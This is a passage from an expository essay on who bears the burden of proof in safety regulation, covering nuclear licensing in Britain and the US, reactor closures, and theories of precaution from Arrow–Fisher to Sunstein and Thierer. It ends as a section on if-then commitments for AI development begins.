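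The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase comes from older mining law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, an accused employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2002 that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because the employer knows what precautions it considered and why it rejected them.

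No fixed ratio defines "grossly disproportionate". Evidence at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s suggested that, for serious risks to the public, the cost might have to be up to ten times the benefit to count as grossly disproportionate. On that basis a British operator would have to install the $15 million pump, because it costs less than four times its $4 million benefit, whereas an owner in the United States could refuse.

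A safety case can fail if the people preparing it assume from the start that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was already safe because Nimrods had flown for 30 years. The regulator therefore has to be able to find the flaws in an argument written by someone who knows the system much better than it does.

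The British system can also push operators to spend a lot on reducing very small risks. A government taskforce led by John Fingleton, a former competition regulator, reported in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear plants. It blamed excessive caution, among other causes, and recommended a clearer limit on how far operators must go to reduce risk.

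### What the burden costs

Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion instead of the planned $14 billion. It is hard to say how much of such overruns comes from having to prove safety. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, calculated that tougher requirements in the 1970s raised the amount of steel in a typical plant by 41% and the amount of concrete by 27%. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down American construction costs item by item. They found that factors outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering services and supervision, caused over half of the rise from 1976 to 1987. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. On recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than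 the industry had assumed.

Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that reactor construction costs in South Korea fell as its utility built similar plants repeatedly, even though Korean plants also need a licence before they can operate. Critics replied that the Korean figures came from the utility without an independent audit. If the figures are right, requiring proof in advance doesn't by itself make reactors unaffordable. Changing the requirements during construction probably raises costs much more, because workers have to tear out and rebuild finished work.

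Greater harm may come from the fuel that people burn instead. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors at once and the rest by April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly power-plant data from 2010 to 2017 to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had filled most of the gap, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They estimated the total cost at about $12 billion a year in their 2019 paper and at €3–8 billion a year in a later version.

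For comparison, if ten closed reactors each had a 1 in 4,000 yearly chance of an accident as expensive as Fukushima, about $150 billion, the expected loss would be $375 million a year, far below even the lower estimate. An accident in a densely populated country could be much worse, since the wind carried most of Fukushima's radiation out to sea. A loss of $1 trillion would raise the figure to $2.5 billion a year, close to the lower estimate. The comparison also depends on what would have replaced the reactors. Supporters of the closures argue that closing the reactors helped build political support for wind and solar power, which the model can't measure.

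Japan shut all its reactors and made each operator show that it met new standards before restarting. In November 2024 the regulator refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because its owner could not rule out an active fault beneath it. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where electricity prices had risen by different amounts after the closures. They found that people used less heating where prices rose more, and estimated about 1,280 extra cold-weather deaths in 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the total would be around 4,600. Officials attribute about 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardships of evacuation and displacement, and one to radiation.

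Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka (2023) instead studied campaigns that asked people to save electricity. They estimated about 7,700 extra deaths a year, mainly because people used less air conditioning in summer. The two studies examine different causes and find deaths in different seasons, so neither total is very certain. But both suggest that keeping reactors closed until their owners had proved them safe killed more people than radiation from the accident did.

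### The American rewrite, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), accuses the agency of trying "to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without regard for the cost, and notes that only two reactors authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. That is not solely because of the NRC, since utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, starting well before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose.

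Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on licence extensions within a year, and limited its fees to enforce the deadlines. He also told it to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power. These changes were procedural. The default is still that an applicant gets no licence if the agency misses its deadline, and the standard of adequate protection is unchanged because it comes from the 1954 Act.

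Part 53, an optional set of rules for new plants, dates from March 2026 and came from a 2019 law and years of drafting. Under the older rules, an applicant must meet general design criteria that the NRC wrote mainly for water-cooled reactors. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that under Part 53 the applicant instead analyses how its design could fail. The applicant must still show that, after the worst accidents in its design analysis, a person at the site boundary would receive no more than 25 rem in two hours, five times a nuclear worker's yearly limit. It also can't rely on any single safeguard against the other accidents it analyses.

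The applicant proposes its own measure of overall risk, which under eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* must be "acceptable to" the NRC and provide "an appropriate level of safety". Some commenters on the draft wanted a fixed number, but the NRC refused and made even its own safety goals optional. The burden of proof and the final finding of adequate protection have not changed, but the applicant now helps choose the test it must pass. The standard did fall on one point, the applicant's finances. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that a company need only appear to be financially qualified, whereas the older rules require it to have the money to build and run the plant, or reasonable assurance of getting it.

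The NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal would make it harder for the agency to order design changes during construction. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the agency could no longer change a certified design merely to make plants more alike. This would add to the regulator's burden after it has approved a plant. Applicants would still have to meet the "reasonable assurance" standard to get a licence. But Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that licence renewals would last 40 years instead of 20, so owners would have to make their case half as often. Applicants could also justify a site near more people by comparing the risks to society with the benefits.

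The NRC's July 2026 radiation proposal would lower what plants have to show. Since the 1970s, owners have had to keep doses below the legal limits and "as low as is reasonably achievable". This duty is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. Trump's order called the model unsound and told the NRC to reconsider it. Mondaq (2026) reports that the agency reconsidered the model and kept it, because the evidence did not support a dose below which radiation is definitely safe. The agency nevertheless proposed to drop the duty and require more protection only as doses pass set thresholds.

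An owner could ignore projected doses to the public below 25 millirem a year, a quarter of the ordinary limit. Suppose 1,000 people each receive 20 millirem a year, and a filter costing $20,000 a year could halve that. The filter would avoid 10 person-rem a year, worth $52,000 at the NRC's figure of $5,200 per person-rem. It would therefore be worthwhile, but the owner would not have to consider it. Most American reactors expose their neighbours to far smaller doses, so the change may matter more for workers and for other users of radioactive material.

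The president's 18-month deadline for final rules passed in November 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 29 December as the planned date for the final licensing rule and 31 December for the radiation rule.

**Evidence from military and government reactors, October 2026.** Under the order, when the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has already tested a design, the NRC should look only at risks that are new in commercial use. The final rule is more cautious. Applicants may cite the earlier approval as evidence, but they must show how it satisfies the commercial rules and address any differences in design, site or hazards. The burden and standard of proof are unchanged, but the evidence is cheaper to produce. Critics quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* worried that some of the data would be classified and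 that the other departments tolerate different levels of risk. The NRC must still review the evidence independently, with fewer experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that interns and fellows would replace the senior people the agency had lost.

**Hearings, November 2026.** The NRC has set up three hearing tracks for cases that open from 3 December. It expects to finish most contested cases in 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six, according to the National Law Review (2026). The applicant's burden and the basic test for admitting a challenge have not changed. But challengers must now name the legal requirement they think the applicant has failed to meet, and NRC staff no longer have to supply a file of documents for the hearing. The NRC dropped a plan to make challengers argue the substance of their case before it decided whether to hear them. The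 changes are procedural, but faster hearings with fewer documents make it harder for neighbours to produce the evidence they need.

The NRC is also reducing the role of its outside safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The committee doubted the evidence for the Detroit reactor in 1956, and Congress made it a permanent legal body the following year. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule of 17 November that ends the committee's routine review of licence renewals and limits it to what the law requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections.

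## The theory of acting before harm, 1974 to 2014

American law did not allow reactors until their owners had made a case for them, but it left some 62,000 chemicals on sale without review. Between 1974 and 2014, economists, lawyers and philosophers tried to work out when each approach makes sense. The threshold B/(B + L) gives only part of the answer, because it assumes that a regulator decides once, knows the probability of harm, and can't rely on lawsuits to restrain the company. In practice, a regulator can often wait and learn more, some mistakes are permanent, and some companies will never pay for the damage they do.

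### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied land that people can develop but can't afterwards restore. They showed that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits undervalues leaving such land alone, because it ignores what people may learn in the meantime.

Suppose an electricity company wants to dam a wild valley. The dam would earn $30 million in its first ten years and $100 million after that. The untouched valley is worth $10 million to visitors over the first ten years. A rare plant grows there, and botanists need those ten years to find out whether it yields a useful drug. There is a 40% chance that it does, in which case the valley would be worth $200 million from then on. Otherwise the valley would be worth $20 million.

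| Choice | First ten years | Later, if the plant yields a drug (40%) | Later, if it doesn't (60%) | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $30 million | $100 million | $100 million | $130 million |
| Preserve for good | $10 million | $200 million | $20 million | $102 million |
| Wait, then choose | $10 million | $200 million (preserve) | $100 million (build) | $150 million |

Waiting is better than either building the dam now or never building it. It costs $20 million in the first ten years but gives a 40% chance of avoiding a $100 million mistake, which is worth $40 million. An analyst who compares only the other two options will recommend building the dam now.

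Economists call the value of keeping the choice open an option value, but they use the term for two different amounts. According to Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" is the value of learning, given that people wait, which here is $40 million. The investment economists Dixit and Pindyck measure how much better off people are being able to wait than having to choose now or never, which here is $20 million. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses Arrow and Fisher's term but defines it in a way that gives the smaller figure.

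The argument for waiting depends on botanists studying the plant. If nobody does, the company will know no more in ten years than it does now, and waiting just delays the dam. The argument also depends on the dam being permanent. If the company could restore the valley for free, it should build at once, collect the $30 million, and take the dam down if the plant turned out to be valuable. Waiting is worthwhile here only if the chance of a drug is above 20%.

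Impatience also weakens the case for waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing now gains 1 on average, after the cost. An investor who waits to learn the payoff can avoid the loss and gain 1.5 on average, but only in the next period. Waiting is better only if money in the next period is worth more than two-thirds as much as money today.

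This gives a reason to ask more of someone who wants to do something irreversible. Even though the dam looks $28 million better than permanent preservation, the company shouldn't build it yet. But precautions can be irreversible as well. The OECD chapter notes that a government that delays action on climate change may allow permanent warming, but if it acts, it may sink money into equipment it turns out not to need. Likewise, an owner who dismantles a reactor can't restart it when the evidence changes.

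There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option value justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the price people put on losing a year's chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up.

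Arrow and Fisher's argument works best when people can learn without going ahead with a project. Botanists can study a plant in an untouched valley, but nobody can find out whether a pipe sealant crumbles in its eighth year without putting it in a pipe, or at least a laboratory imitation of one, and waiting eight years.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that nobody can predict a technology's social effects while it is young. By the time the bad effects show up, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He thought that this problem affected nearly all new technology.

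His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have predicted the air pollution they would cause. Decades later the pollution was obvious, but by then people had chosen their homes and jobs assuming they could drive. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, part of the obstacle to changing an established technology is political, because groups develop an interest in its survival.

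The dilemma affects both ways of assigning the burden of proof. If a company must prove at the start that its technology is safe, it may have to produce evidence that doesn't exist yet. If an agency must prove harm, it tends to succeed only once the technology has become hard to remove. When the EPA banned asbestos in 2024, it had to let some chlorine plants keep using it for years.

But late control sometimes works. Congress licensed steamboats in 1852, when they already carried much of the passenger traffic on the western rivers, and deaths fell while traffic kept growing. Owners could fit better safety equipment and hire competent engineers without giving up their boats. Collingridge's dilemma is more serious when the harm comes from the technology itself, as with asbestos, or when other people have built on it.

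Collingridge thought decision-makers should choose technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to fix, rather than look for choices they could justify in advance. He did not conclude that governments should demand proof of safety early on. A nuclear power station does badly by his standard because it takes years to build and decades to pay for. A sealant that plumbers can flush out is a better choice, if somebody tests the water often enough to catch a failure.

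### When lawsuits are enough

The economist Steven Shavell identified four conditions that determine when governments can leave safety to the threat of lawsuits. His paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), was published in a law journal the following year.

| Condition | Favours liability | Favours rules in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more | The regulator knows more |
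| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed what the company owns |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Victims can tell who hurt them | The harm is slow, scattered or hard to trace |
| Running costs | Accidents are rare, so there are few cases | Courts would be slower and dearer than inspectors |

The second condition can be very important. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets runs a plant that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $20 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.5%. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm (0.5% × $10 billion), leaving society $30 million better off. But the firm can't lose more than $1 billion, so the precaution is worth only $5 million to it (0.5% × $1 billion), and it won't spend the $20 million. It would do so only if it had at least $4 billion to lose.

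A rich firm can reach the same result if its victims don't sue. Suppose the firm has more than $10 billion, but the harm is a common cancer and only a third of the victims can show that the plant caused it. The firm then expects the precaution to save it about $17 million, which is still less than the precaution costs.

But a regulator who knows too little can also get it wrong. Suppose the precaution costs $20 million at half of the plants and $80 million at the other half, and only the owners know which are which. If the regulator orders every plant to take it, society gains $30 million at each low-cost plant and loses $30 million at each high-cost one, so the rule has no net benefit. If all the owners could pay for the full harm and expected to be sued, the threat of liability would lead only the owners of low-cost plants to take the precaution, which is the best result.

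Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), analyzes a case in which regulators lack knowledge and firms escape part of their liability. Neither regulation nor liability alone reduces risk by the right amount, and combining them is usually best. A regulator can set a minimum that suits most plants, and liability gives owners a reason to do more where extra precautions cost little.

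Compulsory insurance might be a simpler solution, but only if someone is willing to sell the policy. If the firm had to insure itself for the full $10 billion, an insurer that could check for the precaution should charge about $50 million less when the firm took it. In the 1950s, however, private insurers wouldn't cover a reactor for anything close to its worst accident.

Shavell thought that courts and regulators divided the work in a broadly sensible way, since heavily regulated activities tend to be the ones where liability works badly. This is true of nuclear reactors and banks, but industrial chemicals are harder to reconcile with his view. Their harms can take decades to appear and are difficult to trace to a producer, so they fit his case for setting rules in advance about as well as anything does. Yet for forty years American law required the EPA to prove that chemicals were dangerous.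 His analysis is more useful for deciding what governments should do than for explaining what they did.

The knowledge condition also affects who should supply the evidence. A firm usually knows more than the agency about its own product, which is a reason to let it choose its precautions. If the law does require advance approval, the firm's greater knowledge is a reason to make it pay for the tests and present the results.

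### Three wordings of the precautionary principle

While economists were working on these models, environmental treaties began to include a simpler idea, the precautionary principle. It grew out of the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a principle of foresight in 1970s German environmental policy. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, found versions of it in at least fourteen international documents. The versions differ so much that a person could reasonably support one and reject another.

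The most widely cited statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It doesn't specify which measures to take or change who bears the burden of proof under national law.

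In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect. Under their statement, the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, published its own account of the precautionary principle in February 2000. It wanted regulators to begin with a scientific evaluation that identified a possible harm but could not settle how likely it was. Any measure should be proportionate, be consistent with earlier ones, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and be open to revision as evidence came in. The Commission noted that medicines and pesticides already needed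 approval before sale, so their makers had to show that the products were safe. For other products, a regulator could put the burden of proof on the producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule.

| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 | European Commission, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Threat of harm | Possible harm identified by a scientific evaluation |
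| Who bears the burden of proof | Not stated | The proponent | The producer where approval is already required, otherwise case by case |
| What the proponent must show | Not stated | Not stated | Depends on the approval law |
| Role of cost | Measures must be cost-effective | Not stated | Regulators compare costs and benefits, with more weight on health |

The gaps in the Wingspread column matter a lot because, as Sunstein remarks, everything depends on what the party with the burden of proof has to show. If the maker of the pipe sealant had to rule out any harm, no number of houses without observed harm would be enough.

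The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein quotes, sorted versions of the precautionary principle by what they require of a regulator. The mildest would only stop the sealant company from using scientific doubt as a defence against regulation. A stricter one would add a safety margin, for instance by limiting the poison to a tenth of the highest dose found harmless. The next would require the best available technology, perhaps a lining that keeps the sealant away from the water. The strictest would ban the sealant unless the company showed that it posed "no appreciable risk".

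### Does expecting to learn more justify acting sooner?

The Rio wording is meant to rule out putting off action because scientists will know more in a few years. Gollier, Jullien and Treich, economists in Toulouse, tested whether standard economic theory also rules this out, and got a more complicated answer. Their paper *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000) models a product that people consume in two periods and that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on how much of it has built up by the end. They compared how much people should consume in the first period in two cases that start with the same apparent risk. In one, researchers will learn more about the toxicity before the second period, and in the other they won't.

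Expecting to learn more has two opposing effects on how cautious people are today. They can adjust their later consumption to fit the findings, so on average they will be better off and can be less cautious now. But the findings might be very bad, which makes the future more variable. Some people respond by consuming less now, just as they would save more if their future income became less certain. Economists call this tendency prudence.

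The function v turns consumption into well-being. Risk aversion, the dislike of gambles, is A = −v″/v′, and prudence is P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues prove that when the risk is small, or the damage can take only two values, the prospect of better information should reduce consumption now if P is larger than 2A and increase it if P is smaller.

Economists usually describe risk aversion with a single number γ, where v′ = c^(−γ) and c is consumption. Then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c, so P exceeds 2A only if γ is less than 1. Someone with γ = 1 would be indifferent to a coin flip that either doubles or halves their consumption for life, and someone with γ below 1 would take the bet. Most people would probably refuse it, so for them the theory favours consuming more while the research goes on.

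Irreversibility can change that answer. In simulations with γ = 0.5, Gollier and colleagues compared a world where research reveals nothing with one where it could shift even odds of high damage to 70:30. The better research cut present consumption from 10 units to 4. When people could not clear away the toxic stock faster than it decayed naturally, consumption fell below 2. With γ = 1, research made no difference until that limit started to bind, then reduced consumption. With γ = 2, the two effects worked against each other, and consumption could rise or fall.

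The Rio principle has some support where damage is permanent, but scientific uncertainty isn't by itself a reason for extra caution. In a later survey, *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich concluded that the prescription has "a weak economic basis" because other effects can outweigh irreversibility. The result concerns only the effect of future learning, so someone who thinks a substance is probably poisonous still has a good reason to use less of it.

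### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein, an American law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argued that the precautionary principle is either trivial or useless. He accepted the Rio wording and thought it did some good, because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem. But he thought no sensible government demands certainty before it acts, so a principle against demanding certainty doesn't help it decide anything.

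He criticized a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates risks too. Banning nuclear reactors means burning more coal, and holding back a drug for more tests leaves some patients without treatment. If a government must stop whatever causes a possible risk, the principle rules out both building reactors and banning them, as well as doing nothing.

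People don't notice this, he argued, because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more sharply than missed gains, so harm from a new product counts for more than the good it might have done. They tend to think of nature as kind, so they overlook dangers that are already there. They also concentrate on whichever danger is easiest to picture. The FDA's critics had made a similar point by contrasting the boy who dies from a new drug with the boy who dies for lack of one.

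Sunstein suggested that, instead of following the strong version of the precautionary principle, governments match their response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only research, somewhat stronger evidence a duty to warn people, and still stronger evidence controls. American law already treats banks roughly this way, with restrictions that tighten as capital falls.

The objection is strong against a rule that tells governments to stop every possible harm, but weaker against the second half of the Wingspread statement, because a burden of proof doesn't have to cover everything. Under the 1962 drug law, a company may not sell a drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA doesn't have to prove that keeping the drug off the market is safe, so it always knows what to do when the evidence is poor. It may still make the wrong decision too often, and Peltzman tried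 to count those mistakes in his study.

Noah Sachs, another law professor, defended the strong version along these lines in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He described it as a rule that shifts the burden of proof on safety, and saw its main benefit as making clear to firms that they must research the risks of what they sell. The history of American chemical regulation supports him. Under a law that put the burden on the EPA, most companies with a new chemical submitted no safety tests.

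But Sunstein's complaint still applies to how legislatures choose which products must pass the test. Most laws apply it to new products and exempt those already on sale. A household that can't buy the sealant may go on drinking water from lead pipes, which nobody had to prove safe. In his later *Laws of Fear* (2005), he accepted a special rule for catastrophes when officials can't assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, as long as they also count the risks and costs of the precautions.

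### Preparing for the worst case

Philosophers looked for a version of the principle that would be neither trivial nor self-defeating. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel reviews several attempts. He rejects the suggestion that a threat should count only once the evidence for it passes a fixed threshold. The threshold excludes far-fetched fears, but evidence that a precaution would cause harm can pass it too, and then the principle forbids both taking the precaution and not taking it. He also rejects the idea that regulators should consider only the danger they set out to prevent. Giving every surgical patient antibiotics guards against infection, but it would be odd to set hospital policy without asking whether the drugs breed resistant bacteria.

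In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that the core of the precautionary principle is a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own this rule is very cautious. Suppose a product would bring a gain of $100 million if it is harmless and a loss of $30 million if it isn't, while banning it costs $10 million either way. Maximin favors the ban even if harm is very unlikely, because losing $10 million is better than losing $30 million.

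| Choice | If harmless | If harmful | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +$100 million | −$30 million | −$30 million | $20 million |
| Ban | −$10 million | −$10 million | −$10 million | $110 million |

Maximin favours banning the product, because the worst loss is $10 million with a ban and $30 million without one. Some writers have also interpreted the precautionary principle as a rival rule, minimising the greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what people get and the best they could have got. This rule favours allowing the product, because regret could reach $110 million with a ban but only $20 million without one. Steel points out that the precautionary principle can't be identical to both rules, because they contradict each other.

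Gardiner therefore limited maximin to cases that, in Steel's summary, meet four conditions: nobody knows anything about the probabilities, the precaution is certain to prevent the catastrophe, the precaution costs very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. If the ban cost $1 million and the product could do $10 billion of damage for a negligible gain, maximin and the regret rule would both favour the ban.

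Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy. The rules agree in the core case, so it doesn't show which of them to follow when precautions are expensive, and most real disputes are about expensive precautions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices in navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that ranking precautionary principles by strength makes little sense.

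Closing Germany's reactors clearly fails the cost condition. The Elixir Sulfanilamide case comes much closer to meeting all four conditions. Testing the medicine on a few animals before sale would have cost Massengill almost nothing and very probably revealed the poison. Gardiner's conditions are generally easier to meet for a duty to test than for a ban, because a test is often cheap and a ban rarely is. They therefore give a stronger reason to make companies produce evidence than to make them prove beyond doubt that they are right.

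It is also possible to give extra weight to bad outcomes without looking only at the worst one. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better basis for the precautionary principle than dislike of unknown probabilities. One simple form of risk-avoidance starts from the worst outcome and squares the chance of doing better. For the pipe sealant, the worst outcome is a loss of $99,000, and there is a chance of 1 − p of ending up $100,000 better off than that. A risk-avoiding regulator would value approval at

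−$99,000 + (1 − p)² × $100,000

which is above zero only if p is below about 0.5%, half the limit from the ordinary formula. The stakes haven't changed, so this is an argument for a stricter standard that doesn't rely on losses growing faster than gains. But a patient or a household might reasonably want to take more risk than the regulator does, and the squaring is only one of many possible weights.

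### Steel's test of consistency

Steel thinks the way out of Sunstein's dilemma is a precise definition of proportionality, the idea that a precaution should fit the threat. He divides it into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution not also forbid it. Efficiency requires choosing, among the consistent precautions, one that causes less harm and costs less.

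Germany's reactor closures illustrate the consistency test. If a version of the precautionary principle requires governments to stop any activity that could plausibly kill 1,000 people, it requires Germany to close its reactors, because an accident could kill that many. But the closures were estimated to cause about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, so the same version forbids closing them the way Germany did. It therefore fails the test, and the government has to change either the version or the precaution. It could, for instance, close the reactors only as fast as it could replace them with wind and solar power.

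A government could also raise the threshold of harm, so that the principle covers only activities that could make a whole region uninhabitable. A reactor might do that but smoke from a power station wouldn't, so closing reactors would then pass the test, even though the closures might kill more people than they save. The efficiency requirement should rule out some of these closures, because better flood defences and backup generators would reduce the same danger with far less harm. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the test doesn't show which choice is right. But it does require a government to apply the same standard of evidence and harm to its own precaution as to the activity it wants to stop, which the Wingspread statement doesn't.

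### Which side of the Atlantic is more cautious?

By 2000 the EU had written the precautionary principle into its treaties, while American officials denied that any such universal principle existed. Sunstein reports that one of them compared it to a unicorn. Europe had far stricter rules on genetically modified crops and beef hormones, but the United States was stricter about mad cow disease in blood donations, and its drug law had made companies prove effectiveness since 1962. Many people concluded that Europe now made companies prove safety while the United States waited for harm, usually because they had the crops and hormones in mind.

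Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, led a project that tried to compare how strictly Europe and the United States regulated risks without picking famous examples. For a study published in 2005, Wiener, James Hammitt and others drew 100 risks at random from a list of almost 3,000 risks to health, safety and the environment. For each risk and each year from 1970 to 2004, they recorded whether Europe or the United States regulated it more strictly or whether there was no difference.

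Averaged over all the risks, there was no significant difference between Europe and the United States across the period. There was some evidence of a modest shift towards stricter European rules from about 1990. Trends varied widely from one risk to another, and the most common pattern was no change in relative position. The case studies in the project's book, *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), were similarly mixed.

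A random sample is much better evidence than a few disputes that reached the newspapers. But the study counts each risk equally, so a rule about a rare hazard matters as much as one about smoking. It also compares strictness, not burdens of proof, and an agency that had to prove its case can still issue a strict rule. The study does undermine the idea that a general principle in a treaty makes a government cautious about all risks. REACH changed more for European chemical companies than the treaty's wording had.

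### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia, made the opposite case in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default", and that critics who wanted to stop one should have to make a compelling case that it would do serious harm. His rule for the burden of proof is close to the one the EPA worked under from 1976.

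Thierer argues mainly that people learn what a technology is good for, and what is wrong with it, by using it. In his view, a society that plans around worst cases will prevent some of them, but it will also lose the best cases without knowing what they were. He adds that people adapt well and can deal with many problems through lawsuits, education, competition and changes in custom. His chief example is the internet. In 1997 the Clinton administration decided that private companies should lead its commercial development and that governments should avoid undue restrictions, and American companies came to dominate it.

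Thierer's argument reverses Arrow and Fisher's assumption about where information comes from. In their example of a valley, people learn by waiting, and going ahead with development destroys the chance to learn. With a phone app, people learn by releasing it, and its maker can fix a bad one within days without permanent loss. Thierer's rule suits products like that, where harm is small, quick to appear and reversible, and where the company can pay for it. It is very poorly suited to a poison whose effects take fifteen years to appear.

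Even the internet is an awkward test of allowing a technology first and relying on lawsuits to deal with harm later, because in 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The companies didn't need a licence, and they faced little of the liability that was supposed to replace licensing. Economists who accept Shavell's analysis wouldn't expect that arrangement to produce the right amount of care.

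Critics can also reply with Collingridge's dilemma, since a rule of acting only on proven harm means acting at the stage when he thought change was hardest. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, an essay on a technology policy blog, treats the dilemma as much the same as the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to develop faster than law. But slow lawmaking can be a reason either to leave a technology alone or to set conditions before it spreads. Taylor Dotson, a scholar of technology and society, objected in 2015 that letting innovators proceed without permission is itself a political decision, because it lets a few people make changes that everyone else must adapt to.

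In 2014 the law professor Nathan Cortez raised a more practical difficulty. He found that the FDA had relied for years on informal guidance for software in medical devices because it was afraid of regulating too early, and that this temporary approach became a lasting one. He recommended that agencies unsure about a new technology write binding rules with an expiry date, so that doing nothing would no longer be the easiest course. An expiry date puts the burden on the regulator to justify the rule again, but only after the rule has been in force long enough to produce some evidence.

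Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse had described a middle course in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), based partly on the early history of genetic engineering. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that moved genes between organisms. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, the biologists resumed work, with the strictest containment for the experiments that looked most dangerous. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made these precautions a condition of its grants in 1976. Researchers then tested whether the altered bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. As the results came in and no one fell ill, the agency relaxed the rules in stages from 1978, and most of the work soon needed no special approval.

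## If-then commitments for AI and the case made for them, 2023 to 2024

The biologists who met at Asilomar could test the bacteria they worried about. In 2023 the people who worried about advanced AI could not test the models they feared, because nobody had built them yet. Neither companies nor their critics could show whether future models would be safe. An if-then commitment lets a company keep developing models if it promises to delay any that reach a stated dangerous capability before the safeguards are ready.

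### How the commitments spread

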